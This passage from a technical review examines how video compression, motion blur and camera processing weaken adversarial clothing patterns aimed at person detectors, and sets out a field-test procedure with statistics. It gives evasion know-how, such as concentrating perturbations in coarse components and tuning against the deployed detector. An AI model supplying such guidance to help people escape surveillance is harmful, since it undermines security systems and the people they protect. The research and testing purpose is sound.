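| 22 | 2.32 Mb/s | 0.89 | 8 | 1 level |
| 32 | 0.63 Mb/s | 0.90 | 25 | 4 levels |
| 37 | 0.34 Mb/s | 0.89 | 45 | 8 levels |
| 42 | 0.19 Mb/s | 0.84 | 81 | 14 levels |
| 47 | 0.12 Mb/s | 0.76 | 144 | 25 levels |

Up to a CRF of 37, the detector performed as well as on lightly compressed video, although the quantization step size had grown almost sixfold. In this range, compression could remove a faint print without hiding the wearer. At a CRF of 42 and above, the detector began to miss objects that carried no pattern, especially small ones. It also did badly on dark or unevenly lit scenes at the highest setting. Adding compressed pictures to its training data raised F1 on heavily compressed video by at most 1%.

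Real encoders discard somewhat more than the table suggests, because they usually round small coefficients down to zero. Blur in earlier stages also brings prints closer to the limit. At a shutter time of 1/25 s, stripes that repeat every 5 cm on a walking person keep a tenth of their contrast, so the difference between the two greys falls from 170 levels to 17. Those stripes would survive at a CRF of 37, barely survive at 42, and be lost at 47.

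### Bitrate caps, keyframes and uneven quality

A camera's quality setting alone doesn't determine the quantisation step, because many installations also limit the bitrate. Axis' *Bitrate control for IP video* compares the control methods most common in the company's products and reports that other suppliers widely use a constant bitrate.

- With a variable bitrate, the encoder keeps the image quality steady and uses more data when more happens in the scene.
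- With a maximum bitrate, it stays below a cap, and an Axis camera manual warns that image quality or frame rate may drop as a result.
- With an average bitrate, it aims for the best quality that fits the available storage.

Bitrate caps matter most in busy or dark scenes. Rain, crowds and the noise that high gain adds at night all produce changes that the encoder can't predict from earlier frames. In the tests by O'Byrne and co-workers, every 10 points of CRF cut the bitrate by a factor of about 3.5, so if a scene suddenly needs 3.5 times as much data as its cap allows, the encoder must raise QP by about 10 points. Raising QP from 28 to 38 increases the quantization step from 16 to 51 and the smallest difference that survives from 3 levels to 9. A crowd walking into one part of the picture can therefore remove faint detail from a shirt in another part.

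Quality also varies from frame to frame. A keyframe contains a complete picture, and the frames after it mostly record changes. According to the manual of another Axis camera, setting the keyframe interval equal to the frame rate gives one keyframe a second. A longer interval saves bandwidth but may lower the quality.

Between keyframes, the encoder mostly shifts the shirt's earlier image to follow the walker. At 10 m and 25 frames a second, that shift is 5.4 pixels per frame. H.264 can shift a block in quarter-pixel steps, but fractional shifts require interpolation, which slightly softens fine texture each time. When the cloth folds, the shifted image no longer matches it, and the encoder stores the difference as a residual. If the residual rounds to zero, the video keeps showing the cloth as it looked a few frames earlier. A pattern's effect on the detector may therefore vary with the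 keyframe cycle.

H.264 and H.265 also allow a different QP for each block. By default, x264 raises the QP in busy areas, where people notice errors less, and lowers it in flat areas, so it may quantize a busy print more coarsely than the plain wall behind it. Some surveillance encoders use fewer bits on a still background and keep the quality higher where something moves, which would help preserve the print on a person walking. Others let the installer draw a zone that gets better quality, so the same shirt could look sharper inside the zone than outside it.

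### Inside the camera or after it

A detector that runs inside the camera usually takes its frames from the image signal processor, before the encoder, so the effects of compression and decoding described so far in this section don't apply. The detector doesn't necessarily receive more of the pattern, though, because a camera's chip has less computing power than a server and may run a smaller model on a smaller image.

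A detector on a recorder, on a server or in the cloud works on decoded video. *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) presents this arrangement as four steps: camera, encoder, decoder and analysis. Software that searches old recordings also works on decoded video, often of lower quality than the live stream. One site can use a detector in the camera for live alarms and another to search the recordings after an incident, so a pattern might hide the wearer from one detector but not the other.

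Someone judging a particular system can usually find out which arrangement it uses:

- A camera datasheet or settings page that lists person detection as a function of the device suggests a detector inside the camera.
- Recorder software that needs a graphics processor or an analytics licence for each channel suggests a detector on the server.
- Person alerts that continue while the server's analytics are switched off come from the camera.
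- The operator can raise the stream's compression sharply for a few minutes and compare the detector's confidence scores on the same scene. Scores from a detector inside the camera should not change.

The last test needs a big change in compression, since YOLOv5 did equally well at CRF 22 and 37. It also needs to use the stream the detector receives. Axis' *Rate control* describes software commands that set the bitrate for one or several streams on a camera, so the detector's stream may have different settings from the one the operator watches.

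### JPEG as a defence against faint perturbations

Researchers studied compression as a defence against adversarial images long before they studied its effect on adversarial clothing. Most of that earlier work used JPEG, the still-image format, which, like H.264, transforms blocks of pixels and rounds the coefficients. JPEG works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and normally rounds fine detail in larger steps than coarse detail. H.264 by default uses the same step for all frequencies, so JPEG results don't carry over to it exactly.

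The early attacks changed every pixel of a digital image by a few levels, too little for people to notice. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, traces the idea of using JPEG compression as a defence to Dziugaite and colleagues. They noticed that most popular image collections consist of JPEG files, tested whether compression would undo such an attack, and concluded that compression alone was far from an effective defence.

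Other papers were more hopeful about compression as a defense. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that JPEG countered two common attacks on small photographs and traffic signs. One of them, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer, and JPEG easily removed that change. *Shield* (2018) compressed each block of 8 by 8 pixels at a randomly chosen quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80, and retrained the classifier on compressed pictures. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that JPEG2000, a related format, protected better than JPEG, especially at high compression.

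These successes are possible because compression rounds small coefficients to zero and keeps larger ones. A perturbation that randomly adds or subtracts 4 levels at each pixel produces coefficients with a typical size of 4. With a quantization step of 16, coefficients below 8 round to zero, which removes about 95% of them if the block is otherwise well predicted. The same 4 levels arranged as one smooth stripe pattern give a coefficient of 23, which survives even a step of 32. An attacker who expects compression can therefore concentrate the perturbation in a few strong, coarse components.

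Shin and Song soon made perturbations that survive JPEG compression, according to the survey. The survey also notes that strong compression harms ordinary pictures too, while weak compression often leaves the perturbation in place. *Protecting JPEG Images Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reports the same trade-off and proposes an adaptive encoder to address it.

Attacks designed without accounting for compression still lose much of their effect. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested one version of Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs, and found that only 15% of its perturbations survived JPEG compression with almost no loss of confidence. The median loss was 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1.

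Two studies tested whether attacks on video detectors survive compression. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020) used perturbations to make detectors of faked faces fail. After H.264 compression at a quantisation setting of 40 (a step of 64), the perturbations still succeeded 80% of the time on one detector and 91% on another. *CivicBench* (2026) measured attacks on a detector of AI-generated video. Of the attacks that evaded it, 74% still worked after re-encoding at a CRF of 23, and 45% after a video platform's own conversion.

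Faint perturbations are a poor model for a shirt because their contrast is only a few levels, close to the size of the rounding errors in video compression.

### JPEG against patches

Designers can change a patch's pixels by any amount, so rounding should harm it less. In practice, the results depend heavily on how they made the patch.

Compression helped most against patches that researchers optimised separately for each digital image. In *Segment and Complete* (2021), patches of 100 by 100 pixels cut a detector's mean average precision on everyday photographs from 49.0% to 14.4%. JPEG compression raised it to 37.2%, but when the attack took compression into account, the score fell to 18.0%, removing most of the protection. JPEG also lowered the score by 3.4 points on pictures without a patch.

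*DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar effect for digital patches that make robot-control models fail. At JPEG quality 75 and above, the patches remained largely effective in two of four task groups. At quality 50 and below, their success fell to between 0 and 12% in three groups. When the attack's optimisation included JPEG compression, success at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%.

JPEG compression weakened patches meant for printing on clothes less than it weakened the per-image patches. *DePatch* (2024), which trains each part of a patch to work without the others, reports that JPEG raised the detector's average precision on people with the patch from 17.75% to 27.16%, compared with close to 100% on people without one. The designers attribute this resilience to the random changes they made during training, which included similar distortions. Their optimisation also had a smoothness term, which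 the per-image patches lacked. This probably helped too, since it leaves less fine detail for JPEG to remove.

In *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector* (2022), Lei, Jiang and colleagues tried to strengthen a patch's coarse layout by weighting its frequencies during optimisation. When they saved the patches as JPEG files and pasted them into photographs, the success rate fell from 91% to 84% for a patch made with the Leuven method and from 94% to 88% for the new patch. The loss was largest for people who appeared small in the photographs.

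These figures are hard to use for two reasons. The four success rates for the new patch after JPEG are within 0.01 points of those for a different version of the patch without JPEG, so one set may be a copying error. The team also compressed only the patch, at 950 pixels across. If that patch were printed 40 cm wide, one JPEG block would cover 3.4 mm of cloth, while a block of the same number of pixels in the example camera's frame covers 8.3 cm at 10 m.

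Photographs of printed patches are closer to the real case. *Segment and Complete* also used 138 of them, but without any defence the patches produced the intended false detection in only 11 (8%), too few for a useful comparison.

The benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that natural-looking patches are hard to defend against because they differ from the patches used to train defences, not because of their high frequencies. This is another reason to doubt that removing fine detail is a general remedy.

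### Video codecs and printed clothing

Nobody seems to have published a test of printed clothing patterns in footage compressed with H.264, H.265 or AV1 at several known settings. Chang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no one had yet studied physical attacks on video compression. Their own attack, aimed mainly at a neural codec, used a smart light bulb that flickers in computed colours. In a real room, it lowered the video's quality by up to 6.5 decibels and raised the bitrate by up to 1.6 times. These results are weak evidence about printed clothing, because flicker disrupts the codec by changing the picture in ways that earlier frames cannot predict, whereas a print moves with its wearer.

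Indirect evidence suggests that light compression does little harm to the patterns. Several studies, including *DePatch*, filmed printed patterns and took frames from the video, which phones and cameras almost always compress. The Hikvision trial by Huang and colleagues probably used compressed video too, but it compared distances, lighting and poses, not bitrates. Their pattern has smooth seams between its tiles, and they cite earlier work in which smooth perturbations resisted defences better than sharp ones. That is consistent with quantisation, which tends to remove sharp detail more than smooth variation.

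For the example camera with the walker at 10 m, the mechanism leads to different predictions for different streams.

| What the detector receives | Likely effect on a 40 cm print |
|---|---|
| Uncompressed frames inside the camera | no effect from compression |
| Full-size stream, low compression, good light | bold shapes almost unchanged |
| Small 640 by 360 stream | red-green detail below 12.5 cm disappears, while brightness detail survives down to 6.25 cm |
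| Capped stream at night or in a crowd | faint or blurred detail disappears, bold contrast remains |
| Very heavily compressed stream | most weak detail disappears, and the detector also misses people in plain clothes |

These predictions cover what remains of the print, not how the detector responds to it. Compression also adds false edges and flat areas, which can affect the detector in ways that a formula for the quantisation step doesn't predict. The table's predictions are therefore hypotheses until someone tests them by filming the same walk at several bitrates.

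## Why patterns tuned on sharp photographs fail on surveillance video

Each stage of the imaging chain weakens a print in a different way, but the losses all occur because the pattern was optimised on a particular set of images and depends on whatever lowered the detector's score in them. If those images are sharp, that can include fine detail and exact colours that a surveillance camera removes.

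### What the optimisation rewards

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a pattern has only two ingredients, fine texture of strength $f$ and coarse layout of strength $c$. Both must share the same cloth, so $f^2+c^2=1$. In sharp photographs the pattern lowers the detector's score by $4f+3c$ units, so texture is a little more useful than layout. The best choice is $f=0.8$ and $c=0.6$, which lowers the score by 5 units.

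Suppose the wearer walks past a camera with a shutter time of 1/25 s, and motion blur leaves stripes with a 5 cm repeat 10% of their contrast and stripes with a 20 cm repeat 88%. If texture and layout keep the same fractions, the effect drops to $0.10\cdot4f+0.88\cdot3c$, or about 1.9 units. An optimisation that includes the fading puts nearly everything into the layout.

| Pattern tuned on | Texture $f$ | Layout $c$ | Effect in sharp photographs | Effect through the camera |
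|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photographs | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| The camera's own pictures | 0.15 | 0.99 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The pattern tuned on sharp photographs loses 3.1 units on surveillance video, falling from 5.0 to 1.9. The camera accounts for 2.3 of those units, because even the best pattern for this camera reaches only 2.7. The other 0.8 is lost because the pattern was tuned on sharp photographs instead of images from this camera. A test on sharp photographs would also wrongly rank this pattern above the one tuned for the camera.

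Real detectors do not add up effects like this, but the same principle applies. Gradient descent changes each feature of the pattern in proportion to how much that feature affects the score. If the simulation blurs a feature away, its gradient is zero and the optimisation leaves it unchanged.

### The usual training photographs

Thys and colleagues tuned and scored their patch on the INRIA photographs in 2019. In 2026, Yan and colleagues still scored theirs on INRIA and on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. On INRIA, a patch they tuned on YOLOv9 lowered mean average precision to 6.95%, which is a strong result but applies to photographs of this kind.

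Researchers tune patches on INRIA and COCO because the datasets are free and let them compare a new patch with older ones. Cao and colleagues point out that high-resolution driving footage is expensive to collect and that its owners rarely release it.

People appear much larger in these photographs than in surveillance frames. Someone who fills half the height of an average INRIA photograph is about 320 pixels tall. In the example detector's input, a 1.7 m person would be that tall only at 1.7 m from the lens, but the walker's head never comes closer than 2.3 m. At 10 m the walker is 54 pixels tall, about a sixth of the height of the person in the photograph.

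The viewing angle differs too. Photographers mostly stand level with their subjects, while the example camera looks down at 42 degrees on a chest 3 m away.

The software pastes the pattern into a finished photograph. The pattern never goes through the lens, sensor or compression that produced the photograph, so it looks crisp even where the person wearing it is blurred. Replacing the INRIA photographs with surveillance frames would correct the size and angle of the people but leave the pattern too sharp and too colourful.

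Close-up photographs can still be used for tuning if the software simulates the rest of the imaging chain. Cheng and colleagues tuned their full-distance patch on about 2,100 pictures of pedestrians, all chosen to match the scale of someone 4 m away, and used simulation to turn them into distant views.

Image size alone does not predict where a patch will fail. Cao and colleagues tested the earlier method, T-SEA, on seven driving datasets. Its YOLOv2 patch did worst, at about 28%, on the two datasets with the smallest frames, 1,233 by 372 pixels. It did best, at 47%, on a dataset with 1,280 by 720 frames, and reached 34% on the one with the largest frames. The datasets also differ in lighting, the number of people in each picture and how far away they are, and the comparison does not separate these factors.

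### Random changes and the real chain

Expectation over transformation is meant to close this gap by averaging over many random changes to the pattern, but it can prepare a pattern only for the changes on its list. *Vision Transformers* (2025), which tests patches against a newer type of neural network, gives a typical list. The right-hand column compares it with the earlier calculations for the example camera.

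| Change | Range in the optimisation | Example camera |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation within the picture | up to 20° either way | small for an upright walker |
| Size | 25% to 125% | a factor of 5, like walking from 20 m to 4 m |
| Oblique view | shear of up to 0.7 | print keeps 0.74 of its height at 3 m |
| Brightness, on a scale of 0 to 1 | up to 0.1 either way | about 0.29 darker against a bright sky |
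| Contrast | 0.8 to 1.2 times | 0.10 times for 5 cm stripes at 1/25 s |
| Motion blur, hue shift, video compression, grey night picture | none | all possible |

The brightness figure comes from the earlier case, in which a sky that fills half the frame darkens the street from 18% to about 2% of full scale. A tone curve with $\gamma=2.2$ maps those values to 0.46 and 0.17.

A change that is in the list may still have little effect in practice. For example, the list includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 of 255 levels. If software adds this noise to a pattern stored at 300 by 300 pixels and then shrinks the pattern to 13 by 13 by averaging, each new pixel averages about 530 old ones, and the noise falls to about one level. A camera adds its noise after the lens has shrunk the image, so that noise is not averaged out this way.

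*Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) states that the random changes applied to a patch should ideally imitate how it would look in the real world, but that most methods instead use brightness, contrast and simple geometric changes. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) names camera processing, pixelation and compression as stages that weaken physical attacks, and warns that hand-designed changes may not cover the real ones.

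An obvious response is to widen the ranges. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, tested this with patches that should make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. They tuned patches over narrow or wide ranges of one change at a time and then tested them over a wide range. These are the average success rates for the middle third of their 15 target labels:

| Change | No variation | Narrow range | Middle range | Wide range |
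|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (tuned at 7 m; 6–8 m; 5–9 m; 4–10 m) | 22% | 41% | 52% | 57% |
| Sideways turn (0°; ±20°; ±40°; ±60°) | 26% | 34% | 45% | 47% |
| Rotation within the picture (0°; ±45°; ±90°; ±180°) | 6% | 35% | 50% | 49% |

The distances are simulated, and their unit is arbitrary. More random variation clearly helped, but the gains flattened out, and almost every patch failed beyond a turn of 60 to 70 degrees, however wide its range of variation had been.

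Tuning a pattern for varied conditions can also weaken it. Lennon and colleagues found that patches tuned without rotation succeeded nearly every time when upright, while those tuned over the full circle worked at every angle but less reliably at each one. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (Fendley, Lennon and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same trade-off and suggested that it arises because the optimisation has to find one arrangement of colours that works on average, which excludes arrangements that work very well at one angle and badly at others. A shirt on a walking person is hardly ever upside down, so tuning for that angle weakens the pattern in the positions that do occur.

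This explains why the results on random variation seem to conflict. Widening the range helped Lennon and colleagues because their test included the added distances and angles. Stronger colour changes and noise weakened the pattern that Cheng and colleagues tested, because a distant print doesn't look like a noisy one. Near and far views also need different coarse layouts, and plain averaging cannot produce one that suits both.

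Fendley and colleagues found that patches tuned at large sizes kept more of their effect at small sizes than patches tuned at small sizes kept at large ones, which suggests that close-up training pictures are not the only cause of failure. They think a larger patch makes the optimisation depend less on single pixels. Their patches lost effect steeply once they were narrower than about 30% of the image, whereas the 40 cm print takes up 2% of the example frame's width at 10 m. The 30% limit comes from classifiers, which judge the whole image, so it does not carry over to detectors, which judge each region.

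### Coarser patterns from dynamically optimised clusters

Simulating the loss directly is the alternative to adding random variation. The 2025 work by Bagley and colleagues does so for one kind of loss, the mixing of neighbouring colours when a pattern shrinks. It restricts the pattern to superpixels, areas of flat colour, and lets the optimisation choose their shapes:

1. The software groups the patch's pixels into $K$ superpixels with SLIC, a standard clustering algorithm. Each pixel joins the cluster for which $D=\sqrt{\omega D_s^2+D_c^2}$ is smallest, where $D_s$ is the distance in position, $D_c$ the difference in colour and $\omega$ the weight given to position.
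2. It gives all pixels in a cluster their average colour.
3. It changes the patch's size, angle, brightness, contrast and noise at random, pastes it onto people in INRIA photographs and runs YOLOv2.
4. It calculates how the colours should change to lower the detector's score, updates the patch and groups the pixels again.

The fourth step was the difficult one, because a pixel either belongs to a cluster or does not, and such a choice has no usable gradient. The team solved this by holding each pixel's membership fixed during the calculation. With $C$ for the original colours and $\hat{C}$ for the averaged ones, the result is

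$$\frac{\partial\hat{C}}{\partial C}=A\,\Gamma A^{\top}$$

where $A$ records which pixel belongs to which cluster and $\Gamma$ divides by the number of pixels in each cluster. Multiplying by this matrix replaces every pixel's gradient with the average over its cluster. Detail inside a cluster therefore receives no push at all, just as in the simplified example. The boundaries can still move, because the software forms new clusters after each update.

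The next table gives the average precision of several detectors on people with each patch, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The team used only YOLOv2 in the optimisation.

| Detector | Random patch | Leuven patch, 2019 | 4,000 superpixels | 3,600 superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92% | 25% | 22% | 16% |
| YOLOv5n | 92% | 35% | 27% | 34% |
| YOLOv5s | 94% | 33% | 38% | 44% |
| YOLOv5m | 97% | 74% | 62% | 66% |
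| YOLOv5x | 88% | 81% | 78% | 78% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 73% | 69% | 71% |
| DETR | 78% | 51% | 49% | 51% |

The new patches are mostly better, but the margins are small, and on YOLOv5s the older patch does better. The comparison may also favor the new patches, because Bagley and colleagues tried up to 216 combinations of settings, and a patch picked from many attempts tends to look better than a single competitor. They also made a version of the Leuven patch without the printability term, which reached only 45%. If some of that 20-point gap is chance variation between runs, the 9-point lead on YOLOv2 is weaker evidence than it seems.

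The best patches are also finer than the method's aim suggests. On a square print, 3,600 superpixels is about 60 per side. A 40 cm print spans 60 pixels of the example detector's input only when the chest is 2.1 m from the lens. At 10 m, one input pixel averages more than 20 superpixels, so the flat areas disappear from the picture. Any remaining effect must come from a coarser arrangement that the method does not control.

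In the laboratory test with a screen and six cardboard figures, the team averaged the highest detection score in each frame and compared the patches with a black screen and with random noise. They varied the sideways angle up to 45 degrees and the vertical angle up to 20 degrees. For the example camera, that vertical range corresponds to a walker more than about 7 m away. The superpixel patches usually beat the older 2019 patch at these angles. But a screen gives off its own light, so the test did not measure the effects of ink, cloth and lamps. When real people turned, moved and stretched in front of the camera, both the new patch and the 2019 patch failed in most positions.

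### Printed and realistically rendered patches

A patch that depends on properties lost outside the computer should work less well once printed. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* with five objects, including a cup and a stop sign. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial printer. The camera was half a metre away and was the one used for tuning, so neither distance nor a change of camera explains the loss. They attribute it to the printed colours and to changes in pixel values between frames, which occurred even in a still scene under constant light.

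*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is the largest early collection of printed patches, but its results are less clear than the headline figures suggest. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of 60 printed patches in public places. The patches were meant to make a detector report an object that isn't there, such as an apple or a suitcase. The table gives the share of patches that made the detector used to create them report the intended object.

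| Detector | All digital images | All photographs | Digital, small patches only | Photographs, small patches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 5% | 1% |

Overall, success was three to thirteen times lower for the printed, photographed patches than for the digital ones. Much of this drop comes from patch size, because the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the image and a typical photographed one covered about 2%. Among patches that covered less than a tenth of the image, the printed ones did better than the digital ones on Faster R-CNN, and both kinds had low success on the other two detectors. A broader measure, which counts any false object on the patch, still fell by about half or more among the small patches, from 80% to 41% on Faster R-CNN, though the photographed patches were probably smaller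 even within this group. APRICOT's patches create false objects and do not hide people, so it is mainly evidence about how uncontrolled photography affects printed patterns.

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, made digital patches more realistic. They labelled 14,651 road signs in street photographs from around the world, worked out how a flat patch would look at each sign's angle, and matched the patch's brightness and contrast to the sign's. In a check against 44 pairs of real photographs, the rendered colours were off by about 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1.

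They then compared these scenes with the usual simple simulation, in which software pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a random background. Their success rate, like $\text{ASR}_1$, excludes signs that the detector misses even without a patch.

| Detector | Small patch, simple simulation | Small patch, realistic scene | Large patches, simple simulation | Large patches, realistic scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
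| Faster R-CNN | 73% | 39% | 100% | 82% |
| YOLOF | 89% | 39% | 100% | 86% |
| DINO | 57% | 28% | 96% | 84% |

The small patch, a 25 cm square, lost about half its success or more, while the large version, two rectangles of 25 by 50 cm, lost much less. Success in the simple simulation also did not predict which types of sign would be easy to attack in realistic scenes.

Lighting affected attack success more than viewing angle did. When Hingun and colleagues left out brightness and contrast matching, success rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Adding random colour changes or noise during tuning hardly affected the results. On the full benchmark, Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs with the ordinary small patch and 15.4% to 16.1% with the versions tuned on extra variation. The simulation does not include motion blur, camera colour processing or video compression, and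 these could reduce success further on surveillance footage.

Newer tests of printed patches against person detectors largely support the earlier findings. In the 2025 benchmark *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the attacks weakened with distance, but also as the light grew brighter. If patterns failed only because they were tuned on well-lit pictures, brighter light should have helped them. But brighter light also helps the detector find the person, and the test was too small to separate the two effects.

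### Weak patterns or safe cameras

All these failures may be due to poor patterns, which should worry a camera owner because a better pattern might succeed against the same camera. In the simplified example, the pattern tuned on sharp photographs reaches 1.9 units, although 2.7 are possible.

Biton and colleagues optimised a patch physically instead of digitally. A projector projects the patch onto an object, a camera photographs it, and software updates the patch from the photograph, then the cycle repeats. In one comparison, a detector recognised a cup with confidence 1.0 despite a printed patch, but failed to detect it once the optimisation ran through the real camera. In this case, the printed patch failed because of how it was made. The method needs a still object, a suitable surface and a fixed projector position, so it does not transfer to a walking person, but it shows that a real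 camera does not defeat every pattern.

Simulation has had similar results with printed patterns on people. The success rate of Cheng and colleagues' patch rose from 22% to 74% once its design allowed for distance. Wei and colleagues modelled the camera's image processing, and their patterns hid people from detectors across two cameras and four smartphones. In both cases only the pattern changed, so the older patches' failures were weak evidence that those cameras were safe.

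REAP shows the limits of this reply. Hingun and colleagues tuned their patches on realistic scenes from the same benchmark, so those patches had no mismatch to overcome, and the small ones still succeeded on fewer than 40% of signs. The team also tested whether tuning on the simple simulation was to blame, using detectors that they had retrained on patched signs:

| Retrained detector | Patch tuned on simple simulation | Patch tuned on realistic scenes | Separate patch for each sign |
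|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 2.7% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| YOLOF | 12.2% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| DINO | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.7% |

Better training pictures helped on two of the three detectors, but only by a few points. Even a patch made for a single sign in one photograph, a degree of tailoring no printed shirt can match, succeeded at most 28% of the time. Hingun and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because it surprised them. A stronger attack method might do better, and results from sign detectors may not apply to person detectors. Still, part of the loss comes from the scene and the detector, and changing the training pictures doesn't recover it.

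Modelling the chain also doesn't tell the designer which detector the pattern will face. Cao and colleagues tuned a patch on YOLOv2 and pasted it into photographs, so no printer or second camera was involved. By their strict measure, it succeeded 71% of the time against YOLOv2. When only the detector changed, success fell to between 31% (YOLOv4) and 56% (a small version of YOLOv3) across seven others. A pattern by Li and colleagues that accounts for body movement also lost about half its success on YOLOv8, which they had not used for tuning.

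An attacker can partly overcome this by tuning against several detectors at once, as Cheng and colleagues did, though they photographed the panels with a phone. The nearest result on camera hardware comes from *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024), which also simulated creases in the cloth. Its patch hid people 82% of the time in digital tests on YOLOv7, and 65% of the time in physical tests on a small YOLOv3 model running inside smart cameras. Because the detectors differ, the 17-point gap does not measure the camera's effect. The physical result shows that a pattern can beat a detector inside a camera when the designers know which model it runs.

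## Testing a pattern on surveillance video

Published trials rarely use the same camera, lighting and detector as a given site, so the most reliable way to judge a pattern there is to film it with the site's own camera. The operator and the people filmed have to agree to this. The test needs a few volunteers, three kinds of shirt and access to the video that the detector receives.

### The procedure

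1. Write down the system. For the camera, this means the model and firmware, height, tilt, field of view, resolution, shutter and gain limits, and the settings for wide dynamic range, white balance, night mode and compression. For the detector, it means the model and version, input size, confidence threshold and number of frames processed per second.
2. Define success before filming. A detection could be a box that scores above the site's own threshold and overlaps the person by at least half. An alarm could be five frames in a row with a detection, or whatever rule the site uses.
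3. Prepare three shirts of the same cut and cloth: one plain, one with a random print and one with the computed pattern.
4. Mark the positions and paths. For the example camera, these could be standing positions at 3, 5, 10 and 20 m, with eight body directions at each, plus a walk across the view 7 m away and a walk straight towards the camera.
5. Film every shirt on every path by day, at dusk and at night, in random order.
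6. Save the exact stream that the detector receives, together with its scores, including those below the threshold if the software provides them.
7. Mark by hand every frame in which the person is visible, whether or not the detector found them.
8. Report the share of frames with a detection and the share of walks with an alarm, separately for each shirt, distance and light.

At 7 m, the example camera's view is 14 m wide, so a person walking at 1.4 m/s crosses it in ten seconds. With three shirts, three kinds of light, two paths, five volunteers and four repeats, the test has 360 walks, or an hour of footage. Each combination of shirt, light and path gets 20 walks. The standing positions add 288 short clips per volunteer. A tester who is short of time should cut the clips and keep the walks, because walking is a harder test of a pattern than standing.

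If the operator won't say which detector runs on the video, a tester can still run a public one on the same footage, but the result applies only to that detector.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same person and walk in a plain shirt | the detector misses this person anyway at this distance, angle or light |
| Random print of the same size | any busy print would have the same effect |
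| Shirts in random order | the light changed between one shirt and the next |
| Several volunteers | the pattern works only on one build or way of walking |
| A sharp camera beside the surveillance camera | the print is faulty, or the pattern never worked on this detector |
| The detector's own stream | the saved recording is better or worse than what the detector received |

Data from Cao and colleagues show why the random print matters. They pasted random patches and several published ones into photographs from eight collections and scored them by their strict measure, which counts a success only when no detection box touches the hidden person. Against YOLOv4, Thys and colleagues' 2019 patch succeeded in 19.5% of images and the random patch in 18.2%. Without the random patch for comparison, a reader might credit the 2019 design with the full 19.5%, when almost all of it came from covering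 part of the body.

One way to make a good random print is to cut the computed pattern into small squares and shuffle them. The shuffled version has the same inks and average brightness, so the camera's automatic exposure should react similarly. But it loses the coarse layout, which is the part of a pattern most likely to survive the imaging chain at a distance.

Pictures from the sharp camera help explain why a pattern fails on surveillance video. If the same detector misses the wearer in the sharp pictures but finds the wearer in the surveillance video, the imaging chain has weakened the pattern. If it finds the wearer in both, the cause is probably the print or the choice of detector, and the test provides little evidence about the surveillance camera.

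### Distances, angles and light

The nearest position should be as close as people come to the camera. The farthest should be where the detector finds the person in the plain shirt in only about half of the frames, because beyond that there are too few detections left for a pattern to remove.

The walk towards the camera tests changes in the pattern's size and in how steeply the camera looks down on it, with little motion blur. The walk across the view tests motion blur and side views. A chest print is out of sight for at least half of the walk across the view, so if the detector reliably finds the wearer in a plain shirt, the print cannot remove much more than half of the detections on that walk.

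Tests at dusk need the most care because the camera may switch from colour to grey partway through a session, and the shutter time may lengthen from one walk to the next. The tester should keep filming until the switch has happened and note the mode for each walk, along with the shutter time if the camera reports it. At night, the tester should also note which lamps are on.

### Twenty images without a detection

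Suppose that a tester takes 20 independent pictures of the pattern and the detector finds the wearer in none of them. If the true detection rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{20}$. The largest $p$ that still gives the result a chance of at least 5% is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14$$

A common shortcut, the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of pictures, which gives 15% for 20 pictures. A detector that misses the wearer in all 20 could therefore still find the wearer about one time in seven.

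| Independent pictures, none with a detection | Highest detection rate still plausible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Video seems to solve the problem, because five walks of ten seconds supply 1,250 frames. But neighbouring frames show almost the same picture, so they are far from independent. Statisticians correct for this with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

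where $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ the number in each walk and $r$ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same walk. With $m=250$ and an invented but modest $r$ of 0.2, the 1,250 frames contain about as much information as 25 independent pictures. Filming the same five walks at 50 frames a second would add almost nothing. Filming five more walks would double the information.

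### A ten-second walk past the camera

A pattern that succeeds in 90% of frames still leaves about 25 detections in the 250 frames of a ten-second pass. If the frames were independent, the wearer's chance of crossing the whole view without a single detection would be $0.9^{250}$, or practically zero. Even if the detector processed only five frames a second, the chance would be 0.5%. For the wearer to have an even chance of crossing undetected at the full frame rate, the pattern would have to succeed in 99.7% of frames.

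The effect of those 25 detections on the system depends on when they occur, although the rate per frame is 90% regardless. If a system raises an alarm after five detections in a row and the 25 detections fall at random, the chance of an alarm is only about 0.2%. If they all fall within one second, perhaps while the walker turns, the alarm is certain.

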